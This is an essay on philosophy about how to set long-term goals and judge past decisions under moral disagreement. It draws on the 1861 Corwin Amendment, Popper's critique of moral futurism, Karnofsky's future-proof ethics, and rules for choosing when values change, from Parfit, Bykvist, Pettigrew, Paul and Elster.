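# Choosing long-run goals under moral disagreement, and judging present decisions by later moral standards

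## What makes a choice about the future depend on values

In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, a proposed amendment to the United States Constitution that too few states ever ratified. It would have denied the federal government any power to abolish slavery inside a state and barred any later amendment granting that power. The men who voted on it disagreed about slavery, and the rule was meant for people who would live long after them. Parliaments, founders of institutions and drafters of constitutions still face decisions of this kind. Philosophers who write about these decisions ask how to set a goal for the distant future when people disagree about what is right, and when earlier generations, confident in their morals, were often badly wrong.

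Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in November 1860 while insisting that Congress should keep slavery out of the western territories, and Southern states began to leave the Union. Thomas Corwin, a Republican representative from Ohio, offered his text as a concession to the South. It avoided the word "slavery" and referred instead to each state's "domestic institutions". The House first voted 123 to 71 in favor, short of the two-thirds that the Constitution requires. According to the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020), the House then passed the text on 28 February by 133 to 65, and the Senate passed it within days by 24 to 12, exactly two-thirds. Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making the provision "express, and irrevocable".

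It did not stop secession. Eleven states had left by that summer, and in December 1865 the states ratified a Thirteenth Amendment that abolished slavery. But Congress had set no deadline for ratifying the 1861 text, so it remains formally open. In June 2026 the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Repealing Rhode Island's Ratification of the Corwin Amendment* (2026) withdrew that state's approval after 165 years. News From The States reported that Kentucky was then the only one of the five ratifying states that had not withdrawn its approval.

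### Forecast, goal and authority

In *Stopping Time*, a legal history of the amendment, Bryant (2003) reconstructs the debates in Congress, where members argued about several separate issues at once.

Some of the argument was about what would happen. Stephen Douglas, the Illinois Democrat who championed the measure in the Senate, expected ratification to convince the South that the North was not hostile to it. James Mason of Virginia replied that his state would not move "one hair's breadth". This dispute could be settled by seeing what happened, and Mason turned out to be right.

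Lyman Trumbull, a Republican from Illinois, had a different objection. Like nearly everyone in the chamber, he believed Congress had no power over slavery in the states, so he thought the amendment would change little in law. He still refused to support it, because "no human being shall ever be made a slave by my vote". Edward Baker of Oregon, also a Republican, said he hoped for emancipation but put the interests of his own race first. Trumbull and Baker could have agreed on every consequence of the amendment and still disagreed about its merit, because they had different goals.

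Douglas and Benjamin Wade of Ohio also disagreed about who may decide for people not yet born. Douglas held that once the amendment was ratified, nothing short of a unanimous vote of the states could touch slavery. Wade answered that no convention can bind the next, just as no Congress can pass a law that a later Congress cannot repeal. Bryant sides with Wade on the law, because the drafters of 1861 claimed authority only under Article V, the existing procedure for amendments, and the same procedure can undo any amendment it makes. The convention of 1787, by contrast, openly broke the rules of the constitution it replaced and appealed directly to the people.

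That answer concerns legal power. Whether one generation has the moral right to bind another is an older and harder question, and Thomas Jefferson had already denied that right in the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789). He wrote that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", a right to use a thing without owning it, and that each generation stands to the next as one independent nation to another. James Madison replied, in a passage quoted in *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, that the living have a claim only to the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe it to them to carry out the wishes that came with them. Madison's argument has force for roads, schools and perhaps a working constitution. It has little force for the Corwin Amendment, which would have most tightly bound the enslaved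 and their unborn children, who had no vote in 1861 and would have inherited the obligation without the benefit.

Better forecasts would have helped with only one of these disputes. Representative Stanton of Ohio, who supported the amendment, predicted that the free states would soon have the three-fourths majority needed to change the Constitution, and he concluded that slavery required protection from "the progress of public opinion in the free States". An abolitionist could have accepted his prediction and voted against the amendment because it would obstruct that progress. People can use forecasts to learn what will follow from each option, but to rank the options they also need a view about which outcomes are worth having. Nor does anyone gain the right to impose a rule by predicting that later generations will obey it.

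The same holds for predictions about moral opinion. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher separates the question of how human values are likely to change from the question of how they should, and complains that students of the future often expect great technical change while assuming that values will stay the same. Dropping that assumption would improve their forecasts, but they would still have to judge whether to welcome the new values. People sometimes abandon a moral view when they learn that it rested on a false belief about the world, but the fact changes their minds only because they already hold some principle that makes it relevant.

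A *value-laden choice* is a decision whose merit depends on which goals are right as well as on what will happen. Deciding whether to adopt the Corwin Amendment was a value-laden choice, but determining which of two bridge designs will carry a given load is not.

### Uncertain facts and uncertain morals

People who face a value-laden choice are usually uncertain in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the more familiar one with an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. One will relieve it without curing it. One of the other two will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Jill knows exactly what she wants for her patient, so a laboratory test that told the two drugs apart would solve her problem.

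*Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are correct, and no such test is available for it. A senator in 1861 might have known exactly how enslaved people lived and how many people would die in a civil war, and still have been unsure whether preventing the war could justify voting to entrench slavery.

Philosophers express both kinds of uncertainty as *credences*, degrees of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The same senator might have had a credence of 0.9 that the amendment would fail to keep Virginia in the Union, and a credence of 0.6 that voting for it was wrong whatever it achieved. The second belief is much harder to check. Events confirmed the first within months, but no event ever confirms a moral claim in that way, though people do come to agree or disagree about it.

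### Whether a whole society can be wrong

The senator's second number is a credence in a moral claim, and what that claim means depends on what morality is. Philosophers disagree about this, and their answers bear directly on whether an entire society can be mistaken in approving of something.

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone believes. On this view, slavery was wrong in 1861 even in a county where every free person thought it proper, and a whole society can be wrong however sincere its members are. Williams (2015) starts from moral realism in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. He grants that sincerity may reduce the punishment a wrongdoer deserves but denies that it makes the deed any better. He thinks present society probably has grave moral blind spots, since almost every past society had them. Realism alone doesn't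 settle where those blind spots are or whether anyone will ever find them.

*Moral relativism*, in the form that matters here, makes the truth of a moral judgment depend on the standards of a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives the example of polygamy, which may be wrong relative to one society and permissible relative to another. As the entry points out, a relativist can say that a society's *fundamental* standards fix what is true for its members, who may then misjudge what those standards imply. The United States could therefore have been wrong about slavery by its own standards, and the abolitionists who argued before the war from values their opponents already held were drawing out an implication that others had missed. Williams is too quick to treat relativists as holding, roughly, that a society's standards are whatever most of its members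 think, which would mean the majority cannot be wrong.

Relativists cannot allow that a group's fundamental standards are themselves mistaken. They must also explain which group's standards count. Virginia's planters and the people they enslaved lived in the same state, but it is hard to believe that they shared a moral code on slavery.

Other philosophers tie morality more closely to attitudes. *Subjectivists* make moral truth relative to the individual. *Sentimentalists* hold that an act is wrong if and only if someone who observes it feels disapproval towards it. Jesse Prinz, who defends sentimentalism, accepts that people with opposite feelings can both be right. On this view, a senator who approved of the amendment and a modern reader who abhors it would both be right. The reader can condemn the whole Congress of 1861, but her judgment does not show that its members made an error they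 could have found by consulting their own feelings.

*Expressivists* go further and say that moral judgments express attitudes and can be true only in a trivial sense, so "slavery is wrong" works more like a protest than a report. An expressivist may still protest against an entire society, including her own. *Error theorists* hold that all moral judgments are false, including "slavery is wrong". On their view, every society with a moral code is mistaken, and no society has ever done anything morally wrong.

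So the worry about society-wide moral error is strongest for realists, weaker for the more careful relativists, and takes a different form for people who ground morality in attitudes. Someone making a long-term decision can take the worry seriously without settling this dispute, because substantial credence in one of the views on which a society can go wrong is enough. The need to plan for changing values is even less controversial. Danaher observes that even if there are eternal moral truths, people's awareness of them and attitudes towards them have changed repeatedly and will probably change again.

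### Duration, reversibility and effects on later values

Many choices that depend on values are small. A town council that divides a year's budget between a library and a swimming pool is choosing between goals, but next year's council can choose again. Three features make a choice harder to get right, and they vary independently.

One factor is how long the effects last. Jefferson tried to work out when a decision stops binding the people who made it and begins to bind others. Using a French table of mortality, he calculated that half of all the adults alive at any moment would be dead in eighteen years and eight months. After about nineteen years, the majority who had consented to a law or a debt would be gone, so he concluded that every constitution and every law should lapse by then. People now live longer, so the figure would be higher, but the same reasoning gives a rough test. If the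 effects of a choice outlast the majority of those entitled to make it, they are choosing on behalf of other people.

How long a choice lasts is separate from whether it can be reversed. Countries have driven on the same side of the road for generations and could still change, as Sweden did in 1967. A library fire can destroy the only copy of a book in an afternoon. *Lock-in* is a state in which a goal or institution has become very hard for later people to change. If the states had ratified the Corwin Amendment, slavery would have come close to lock-in, only partly because of the amendment's legal wording. Senator Simmons of Rhode Island argued that states that had solemnly promised to leave slavery alone would never break their word, even if the law allowed it.

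An institution can also last because people believe it can't be changed. Bryant notes that Walter Lippmann and Clarence Darrow were among the prominent opponents of the Eighteenth Amendment's ban on alcohol who at first thought repeal impossible. The ban was repealed within fourteen years. Jefferson had earlier argued that a power of repeal is a poor substitute for an expiry date (now called a sunset clause), because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a law in force after most people have stopped wanting it.

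The remaining feature is whether a choice changes later people's values as well as their circumstances. A public debt leaves the next generation poorer but still free to resent the debt. A national school curriculum or an established church helps form the values by which that generation will judge what it inherits. The Corwin Amendment was on its face a change only to the law, but lasting institutions also shape people's values. Had the amendment kept the peace, children in the slave states would probably have gone on learning to regard slavery as normal. War had the opposite effect. No member of Congress who opposed the measure in 1861 gave as his reason that he meant to fight for a constitutional amendment abolishing slavery, but four years later Congress had passed one.

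### The order of work

The hardest decisions have effects that last, are difficult to correct, and shape the people who will live with them. Anyone making or reviewing such a decision first needs a standard to judge it by, which could be present morality, the morality of some future time, the morality people would reach on reflection, or the moral truth if there is one. They need that standard before they can sensibly ask what later moral opinion can reveal, and how far to trust it when the decision has helped to produce it. The next step is to look for wrongs in present practice, because a goal fixed today may perpetuate them.

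If disagreement remains after that search, the decision-maker has to compare the options under each moral view that people find credible. They then need a rule for choosing an option, including when the views can't be measured on a common scale. The rule may favour waiting, or handing the choice of goals to a longer process of reflection, so the next question is how much to leave open. The last question, asked in retrospect, is whether a decision was wrong and whether the people who made it could have known. Rhode Island's legislators judged their predecessors in this way in 2026.

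## Choosing the standard: present, future, idealised or true

In 2026, Rhode Island's legislators withdrew their state's approval of the Corwin Amendment, judging a vote of 1861 by the morality of 2026. They could instead have asked whether the vote was wrong by the beliefs of the men who cast it, by the beliefs those men would have reached with more knowledge and thought, or regardless of what anyone believed. For slavery, these standards mostly lead to the same condemnation, and only the men's own beliefs offer them much of an excuse. Someone setting a rule now for the people of 2200 can't rely on such agreement and has to choose a standard.

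### The four standards

The decider's own present moral beliefs are the easiest standard to apply. She knows roughly what they are, they motivate her to act, and other people can hold her to them. In one sense she cannot avoid them, since even a decision to defer to somebody else rests on a present belief that deferring is right. But using her beliefs to make a judgment differs from holding that those beliefs are what make it correct. A physicist works with the theories she accepts and still expects some of them to be false. A decider who takes her present beliefs as the standard itself can discover that they conflict, or that she misapplied them, but never that they were fundamentally wrong. Simple subjectivists and relativists can accept that result, but realists cannot, and they use present beliefs only as a starting point.

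The *later standard* is the moral beliefs that people will in fact hold at some future time. It does not depend on what the decider wishes, and historians will eventually be able to find out what it was. Later people will also know things that she does not. We now know, for example, that the courts that executed women for witchcraft were wrong about whether witches exist, and people who live after a policy has ended can see what it did. But when she decides, she can only guess at later beliefs, and "later" does not specify a date. The people of 2100 may disagree with the people of 2300, and with one another.

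Anyone can treat later opinion as evidence of what is right, but only an unusual view of morality implies that later opinion *makes* a decision right. Ordinary relativism does not imply this, since a relativist who judges people by the standards of their own society has no reason to apply the standards of 2200 to a legislator of 2026. The legislator may still care what later people want because they will have to live under her laws. That is a moral principle she holds now, and she can hold it while expecting later people to be wrong about many things.

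The *idealised standard* is the moral beliefs that people would hold after better information and reflection, whether or not anyone ever holds them. A decider can use it to find fault with her own age and with later ages too, since a society might drift away from it for centuries. The difficulty lies in the word "better". Somebody has to specify whose beliefs the process starts from, what information it adds, and which changes of mind count as reflection rather than indoctrination or exhaustion. Two people who start from different values might reason faultlessly and still end apart, and no one can observe the result. (The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* is a proposal to have a machine work it out.)

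Philosophers with different views of moral truth can all use the idealised standard. Ideal observer theorists hold that moral truth is what a fully informed and impartial judge would approve. Constructivists similarly hold that it is what a suitable procedure of reasoning would produce. A realist can regard careful reflection as the best way to discover moral truths that do not depend on it. Someone who denies that there are moral truths may still want to live by the principles she would embrace if she knew more.

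The last standard is the moral truth, if there is one. By this standard everybody could be wrong, even people who had reflected for a thousand years. For a moral realist, it is the reason to care about the other three standards. But it gives no practical guidance. For example, resolving to vote for whatever is truly right doesn't help a legislator decide how to vote.

The number of distinct standards depends on what morality is. For a realist, the present, future, idealised and true standards can all differ. For a simple subjectivist, the true standard is the present one, and for an ideal observer theorist, it is the idealised one. An error theorist believes there is no true standard, and so could adopt one of the other three only for non-moral reasons. Later opinion has the final say on what is right only if moral truth is whatever later people believe.

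### Popper on siding with the future

Karl Popper (1945) called that position *moral futurism* and attacked it in the second volume of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, in a chapter on the moral theory of historicism. He used *historicism* to mean the belief that history follows a course which people can discover and must go along with. He wrote the book in New Zealand while fascism spread through Europe, including his native Austria, and described it as part of his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

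Popper's argument begins with the present standard. *Moral positivists*, as he uses the term, hold that the only moral standard is the one that exists. No one can then criticise the existing order on moral grounds, because that order supplies the standard. In practice this means that might is right. Popper attributed the view to Hegel. Walter Kaufmann (1959) attacked Popper's chapter on Hegel as the fullest statement of a popular legend, but Popper's argument works whether or not Hegel held the view.

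The moral futurist replaces the positivist's existing order with the coming one, and holds that "coming might is right". By the same reasoning, no one can criticise the coming order, whatever it turns out to be. Moving the standard to the future doesn't solve this problem, because the future may start tomorrow or in five hundred years, and the present is itself the future of the past. A German of 1840 who adopted the morality of a century later would have adopted the morality of the Nazi state.

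Popper also questioned motives. A moral futurist may call the conservative a coward for siding with the powers that be. The conservative can answer that the futurist sides with the powers that *will* be, which is no braver. Popper thought that people who say history will judge them are treating success as the standard, and that many of them would be ashamed to admit that they worship success in the present. They also risk little by making the appeal, since they will not live to see the final outcome. Politicians of all leanings still make it. According to an essay in Time, Xi Jinping assured business executives in the summer of 2020 that his government was on the correct side of history, while Donald Trump's supporters expected history to condemn his opponents.

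Someone could accept all this and remain a moral futurist by conceding that the coming order is beyond criticism. Popper's argument does not refute that position, but few people would make the concession once they had a particular future in mind. Popper did not think that Marx had really made it either. He read Marx as hating capitalism because it resembled slavery, a moral objection that would stand even if capitalism were certain to last.

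The argument depends on separating facts from standards. Popper wrote that we cannot learn from nature or history what we ought to do. He returned to the point in a 1962 addendum, which the online guide *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013) summarises. People use standards to evaluate facts, not the reverse. A person's approval of something is itself a fact, so "our likes and dislikes are facts which can be evaluated like any other facts". If so, the approval of people in 2200 can be evaluated in the same way as the approval of people alive today.

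In the addendum, Popper also answers the complaint that moral truth is useless because nobody has a test for it. He thought that scientists aim at true theories by proposing ideas and looking for errors in them, without any test that would confirm they had succeeded. He thought people could treat moral standards the same way, and learn from policies that go wrong. He granted that moral intuition is indispensable and something like seeing the truth, but thought it often leads people dangerously astray. He also didn't think that having an absolute standard would end disputes, since an opponent could refuse to accept it.

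The word "might" in Popper's argument suggests that beliefs prevail because powerful people impose them. Some do, but others spread because people met a better argument or learned a relevant fact. A decision-maker who trusts later opinion for that second reason is trusting the arguments and the facts, and would stop trusting it if she learned that secret police had spread it. Popper's objection does not apply to her, because she has already moved from the later standard to something closer to the idealised one.

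### Improvement and mere change

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, made that move explicitly. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had earlier proposed what he called *future-proof ethics*, which means making decisions that will look better in hindsight, after a great deal of moral progress, than decisions based on intuitions absorbed from one's peers. He drew on the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who had pointed out that common-sense ethics once endorsed slavery and bans on homosexuality, and asked whether people today can do better by the standards of the future.

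Many readers took this for moral futurism and asked why we should care what later people think if they will merely be different. One reader imagined that an immortal totalitarian regime was about to take over the world permanently. The surest way to future-proof one's ethics would then be to adopt the regime's beliefs immediately.

Karnofsky replied that he meant ethics that has "improved", not merely changed. Progress covers only changes that the reader would count as progress, whether because they come closer to an objective truth, because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, or for some other good reason. It need not involve other people, since a person can aim at decisions that she will approve of after more thinking and learning. On this definition, the regime's victory gives nobody a reason to adopt its beliefs, and Popper's objection does not apply, because a future order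 can fall short of improved ethics just as a present one can. The standard is also no longer tied to a date, since improved ethics might never arrive, or someone with unfashionable views might already hold it.

Critics of the original proposal had also called it circular. People trust the ethics that future progress would produce because they think there has been moral progress before, and they think so because earlier people fell short of present ethics. The method meant to correct present ethics is therefore justified by present ethics. In *Moral progress a controversial yet important idea*, a writer for the London School of Economics describes much the same practice among researchers, who show that moral progress has happened by pointing to changes that now count as common-sense improvements. A devout man of 1400 who was shown the present could use the same reasoning, with his own ethics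 as the standard, to conclude that morality had steadily declined.

Moral opinion can seem to approach the truth even when it is only drifting. Suppose that it moved one unit each century, in one direction or the other at random. The typical distance (the root mean square) between opinion today and opinion *k* centuries ago would be √*k* units, or three units for nine centuries ago, two for four, and one for the last century. People today would see their ancestors' views getting closer and closer to what they now believe is true, although nothing had improved. They should also expect opinion to move away from theirs again over the coming centuries.

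Similarity to present views is therefore no evidence of progress. Such evidence would have to be something a person could recognise without already sharing the present conclusion, such as the correction of a factual mistake. How much it could prove is a question about evidence rather than about standards. But Karnofsky addresses his argument to people who already accept that some past change, such as the growing acceptance of homosexuality, was a real improvement, not to the man of 1400. Accepting this commits them to the view that large numbers of sincere people were wrong, which gives them some reason to suspect that they are wrong about something too. The argument is not circular, but it does not tell them which of their beliefs to suspect, and a reader who is unmoved by the examples can reject it. Karnofsky acknowledges that he has a deep disagreement with such a reader and nothing further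 to offer.

He also claims that the proposal works with or without moral realism. He thinks morality is not objective, but he still cares greatly about what a future version of himself who had reflected and learned more would think of his choices. He compares this to taste in art, which he regards as subjective, though he thinks some taste is worth cultivating. He calls his position "moral quasi-realism". Philosophers usually use that name for a different view, that moral judgments express attitudes but people may still properly call them true. Karnofsky's view is nearer to an ideal observer theory, or to a plain denial of moral truth combined with a personal aim.

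Moral realists and anti-realists can share a motive for looking beyond present standards. A realist wants to get closer to the truth, an anti-realist like Karnofsky wants to act as his better-informed self would wish, and both have reason to distrust what their neighbours take for granted. The realist may add, as one reader did, that truth is the only goal worth having and that talk of the future adds nothing to it. But their verdicts can differ. If everyone reflected as well as anyone could and still agreed on something false, the realist would call it an error, while Karnofsky would have no grounds to. Karnofsky dismisses as silly the view that morality is just the arbitrary code of one's time, but he gives no argument against it. He may also be excluding too many people, since a careful relativist can count it as an improvement when people come to see what their own fundamental standards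 imply.

### Imagining people who look back

We can also use future people as an aid to the imagination, without claiming that their opinions settle what is right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks us to imagine that humanity survives, and that its descendants spread through the stars and do profoundly good things there over billions of years. Their records show that the twenty-first century ran a serious risk of destroying itself, that responsible people could foreseeably have lowered the risk, and that no other species would ever have built anything comparable. He then asks us to imagine these descendants tracing their history back, past everything they love, to a single planet and some ten billion people, who barely noticed that all of it depended on them.

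When Carlsmith reads certain dead authors who looked ahead, he feels that he shares a picture of the world with them. Seneca wrote nearly two thousand years ago that one lifetime was too short to study the heavens and that long ages of research would reveal what was still hidden. Walt Whitman addressed poems to readers a century or more away. Carlsmith hopes that distant descendants might feel the same way about people who now take the whole future seriously.

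Carlsmith aims the exercise at readers who already believe that the future could be vast and good and that present choices endanger it, but who feel nothing about it. It can help them imagine future people as individuals with friendships and funerals, rather than as a number. It can also embarrass them in a useful way, because Carlsmith imagines the descendants recognising which parts of present concern for the future are self-serving or fashionable, and counting what that concern left undone. He calls the exercise a mixture of thought experiment and fantasy, and says it is neither a forecast nor an argument.

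The exercise assumes that the people who look back exist, are wise and are glad of their history, and that what they do is good. Carlsmith concedes that real descendants might not share our terms or find the same things important, and that in bad futures they would find present hopes naive or would not exist. These judges therefore represent the idealised standard, even though they live in the future.

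Their relief is also less informative than it seems, because almost any people who value their own way of life will be glad of the events that led to it. Historians of a slave empire that had lasted ten thousand years could shudder in the same way at how nearly its founders lost their first battle. A decider who tries the exercise can check her reaction by imagining descendants like these instead. Whatever part of it disappears came from her own values, which she had built into the imagined audience.

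### A practice that later people accept

The standards differ most clearly when later people accept something that horrifies people now. One of Karnofsky's readers described a far future in which artificial wombs have made pregnancy obsolete. Parents commonly raise several babies until they are about three months old, choose the one whose personality and sleeping habits they like best, and have the others painlessly killed, which everyone considers normal.

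Suppose a legislature today can entrench a rule that would prevent the practice, and a member somehow knows that the practice will become normal without the rule. For simplicity, suppose also that the rule would affect only what later people do, not what they believe.

The practice is monstrous by her present beliefs, so she has a strong reason to vote for the rule. She might still vote against it if she shares Jefferson's view that no generation may bind another, but then one of her present beliefs would have outweighed another, and her opinion of the killing would not have changed.

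The parents of that age approve of the custom, so it is harmless by the later standard and the rule would only obstruct it. A moral futurist therefore has to vote against the rule, and he cannot even call the custom regrettable. The later people's calm doesn't affect his verdict, and it should have little effect on anyone else's, since many slaveholders were calm too.

She can't apply the idealised standard until she knows why they accept the practice. They may falsely believe that a child feels nothing before its fourth month. Better information would then undermine their view, and the idealised standard would probably condemn what the later standard permits. Or they may know every relevant fact and accept the practice because of an argument. The philosopher Michael Tooley argued in 1972 that a being has a serious right to life only if it has a concept of itself as continuing through time,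 which young infants lack. If the people of that future had examined this argument for centuries and found it sound, reflection that starts from their beliefs would not lead them to reject the practice.

If she started from her own moral views, with the same facts and the same centuries to reflect, she might come to accept the practice, or she might still think that any view permitting such killing must be wrong. If careful reflection leads the two sides to different conclusions, there are two idealised standards. Someone who equates moral truth with the outcome of reflection must then either say that the practice is right for them and wrong for her, or find a flaw in how one side reflected.

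A realist does not face that choice. For him, if three-month-old infants have a right to life, the practice is mass killing, however many generations have reflected on it. If they have no such right, the legislator's horror is mistaken in the same way as the horror a man of 1400 would feel at two men marrying. One of these is correct, but she cannot consult the true standard to find out which. She can consult only her own intuitions, other people's arguments, and the later people's reasons, if she could hear them. If she votes for the rule, it will be because she believes that the practice is wrong and that no good argument would change her mind, and she could be mistaken about either.

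## When the decision shapes the values of those who will judge it

The legislator in the artificial-womb example could vote without worrying that her rule would change anyone's beliefs. Few real legislators can do this, because children who grow up under a rule usually come to think it is sensible.

Suppose a parliament must choose a school system for a new country. Policy A trains children to put their community first, and policy B trains them to pursue their own ambitions. Suppose the parliament can also forecast how the graduates of each system would, as adults, rate both policies out of 10.

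| Who is judging | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates of A | 9 | 3 |
| Graduates of B | 4 | 8 |

Whether the parliament adopts A or B, the next century's adults will be glad of the choice. A member can defend A by correctly predicting that later people will approve of it, but her opponent can defend B in the same way, so their predictions don't help settle which of them is right.

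Comparing the scores does not reliably break the tie. A's graduates give their own system a 9 and B's graduates give theirs an 8, and A's graduates prefer their own system by six points, compared with four points for B's graduates. But people who learned to put the community first may be readier to praise its institutions, so that their 9 means no more than the others' 8. The extra point could also reflect how thoroughly A's schools shape their students' values, which is no reason to choose them.

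The same difficulty arises with *nudges*, ways of presenting a choice that steer people without forbidding anything. One test of a nudge is whether the people it steers approve of it. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew takes up L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's 2019 objection that someone may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it led her to an experience that changed her values.

### A policy that its own graduates condemn

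Now suppose that B's graduates would rate A at 8 and B at 4, while A's graduates still rate A at 9 and B at 3. The graduates will then prefer A whichever policy the parliament picks, so if it picks B, the people educated under B will think A would have been better.

This counts against B, but how much depends on what B's schools do to their pupils' judgment. Most institutions teach people to think well of them. If B's schools did that and their graduates still wished for A, the parliament should listen, because the graduates would have reached that view despite their schooling. But B's schools might instead raise their pupils' standards. Pettigrew gives the example of Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and the book will fall short of them. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and regret not having written a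 book that would have met them. Her disappointment with the book would hardly prove that she should not have written it. Similarly, pupils taught to criticise may judge their school more harshly than pupils taught to be content, so a parliament that treated such criticism as decisive would have a reason to prefer docile graduates.

A's schools cannot have caused B's graduates to prefer A, so their preference is better evidence for A than the approval of A's own graduates. It is still not conclusive, because both groups descend from the same founders and may share a prejudice that neither system changed.

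### Rules for people whose values will change

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in the life of one person, where a choice such as becoming a parent or emigrating will change what she cares about. Some of their rules depend on what the chooser values now. To apply them, we return to the original table and assume that the present parliament rates A at 5 and B at 7.

The simplest rule is to act on one's present values. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defended this rule for desires that rest on value judgements. He borrowed Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Parfit argued that it would be clearly irrational for the man to give his future values equal weight, because he would be treating what he now thinks worthless as equal to what he thinks justified.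 If the man expects to grow wiser and can foresee how he will change his mind, he has in effect changed it already.

By this rule the parliament adopts B, by 7 to 5, and ignores all four forecasts. Parfit raised the main objection, which is that it seems arrogant to assume that one's own present values are the best justified. He also saw that anyone who accepts this objection must give weight to the values of every other person who is as likely to be right, as well as to those of her own future self. Parfit felt drawn to both the rule and the objection.

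A person who trusts his present values may want to protect them from his later self. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagined a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically, revocable only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and in middle age he does ask. Parfit thought that she might reasonably feel bound to the young man she married, and might believe that the older man, whom she regards as only his later self, cannot release her from her promise.

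A parliament that followed the Russian would adopt B and tell the courts to refuse any later request for A. Under the original table nobody would make that request, because B's graduates like B, but under the altered one the courts would be holding people to a system they rate at 4. The older Russian is sane and sober, and Parfit acknowledged that most of us believe a person of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. The parliament's case is weaker than the Russian's because he bound himself, while the parliament would bind the adults of the next century, who never asked for such a promise.

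Krister Bykvist's rule relies on later feelings instead. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) describes someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Bykvist concludes that she should compare how she would feel about each life while leading it, and ignore how she would feel about a life she never leads. This removes the 3 and the 4 from the table and leaves 9 against 8, so the parliament adopts A.

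Bykvist was writing about prudence, which concerns what is good for the chooser herself, and his rule becomes riskier when a government applies it to others. The rule counts approval in full no matter what caused it, so a drug that made people rate any life at 10 would beat both school systems. It also requires the two groups' ratings to be on the same scale. Bykvist raises a deeper problem in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, where he argues that we risk incoherence if we hold both that our preferences determine what is better for us and that our desires determine what is good for us.

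Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, tries to give every self a say. He had struggled for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He proposes that a chooser should treat herself as Pettigrew elsewhere describes himself, as a collective of past, present and future selves. She uses her present beliefs about what will happen, but takes a weighted average of how all these selves value each outcome, with weights that add up to 1. If the parliament gives its own values a weight of *w* and those of later people the remaining 1 − *w*, then

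value of A = 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*

value of B = 7*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − *w*

A ranks higher if *w* is below one third, and B ranks higher if it is above. Like Bykvist's rule, this one leaves out the 3 and the 4, because nobody will hold those opinions about the policy they actually live under.

The result depends entirely on the weights, which the present parliament sets. Pettigrew concedes that the rule's verdict can also vary with how finely the chooser describes the outcomes, though not when, as here, she knows how values will develop and expects no new evidence. He also has to assume that different selves' ratings are comparable, which some philosophers deny, and he spends a chapter defending this assumption. His reason for averaging values but not beliefs is more doubtful. He argues that a group's members share a goal in forming beliefs, which is to get the world right, so the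 group can rely on one member's well-informed beliefs. They share no such goal in their values, and anyone whose values the group ignored could complain. A moral realist will answer that people do share such a goal in their moral values, and that averaging a true moral view with a false one makes the result less true.

All these rules take the ratings as known. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul doubts that a chooser can know them. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Someone who has not had the experience cannot work out its value by imagining it. Paul suggests that the chooser ask instead whether she wants to discover what the new life will be like, including the new preferences it will bring. The parliament would then set aside the forecasts and ask whether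 it wants to discover what life under A is like.

The usual objection is that other people's reports can supply the missing knowledge, as when someone watches her friends become parents. Paul replies that a choice based on such reports is not authentically the chooser's own. Authenticity is less of a worry for the parliament, since its members will not go to these schools. But nobody has tried the system, so the parliament has no reports from people who grew up under it. And while a woman may reasonably have a child to find out what being a mother is like, a parliament that adopted A to find out what it is like would be experimenting on other people's children.

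In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour to illustrate *adaptive* preferences, which form when people adjust what they want to what they can get without noticing. He distinguished these from desires that people cultivate deliberately or acquire by trying something. In his view, satisfying adaptive preferences does not show that an arrangement is good. The parliament would therefore have to find out why A's graduates rate B at only 3. If they have talked themselves out of wanting a life that is closed to them, it should set the 3 aside and distrust the 9. If they had lived abroad under something like B and come home, it could trust the 3. Without that history, the parliament cannot use Elster's test to choose between the policies.

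The trouble with the test is that everyone forms preferences within limits. A woman who comes to love the only trade open to her may have found something worth loving. Officials who dismiss what poor people say they want as merely adaptive can end up overruling the people they meant to help.

### The power of earlier generations

The literary scholar C. S. Lewis applied this worry to the whole human race in *The Abolition of Man* (1944). He argued that what we call man's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. He thought that those who write on social matters miss part of this because they leave out time. Each generation shapes the next, but it also limits its predecessors' power by rebelling against what they handed down. Lewis imagined an age that learned, through eugenics and a perfected psychology, to make its descendants whatever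 it pleased. Everyone born afterwards would be weaker, even with better machines, because that age would already have settled how they would use them. A few hundred planners would rule billions of people not yet born.

Planners like these would not need to forecast the ratings in the table, because they could choose them. Lewis also argued that no idea of duty or goodness could guide their choice. They would see such ideas as something they knew how to produce in people's minds, and would be left with only their own impulses to act on. His argument applies only to planners who no longer believe that anything is really good. A planner who sincerely thinks A is right still has a reason to impose it, and such planners are surely more common.

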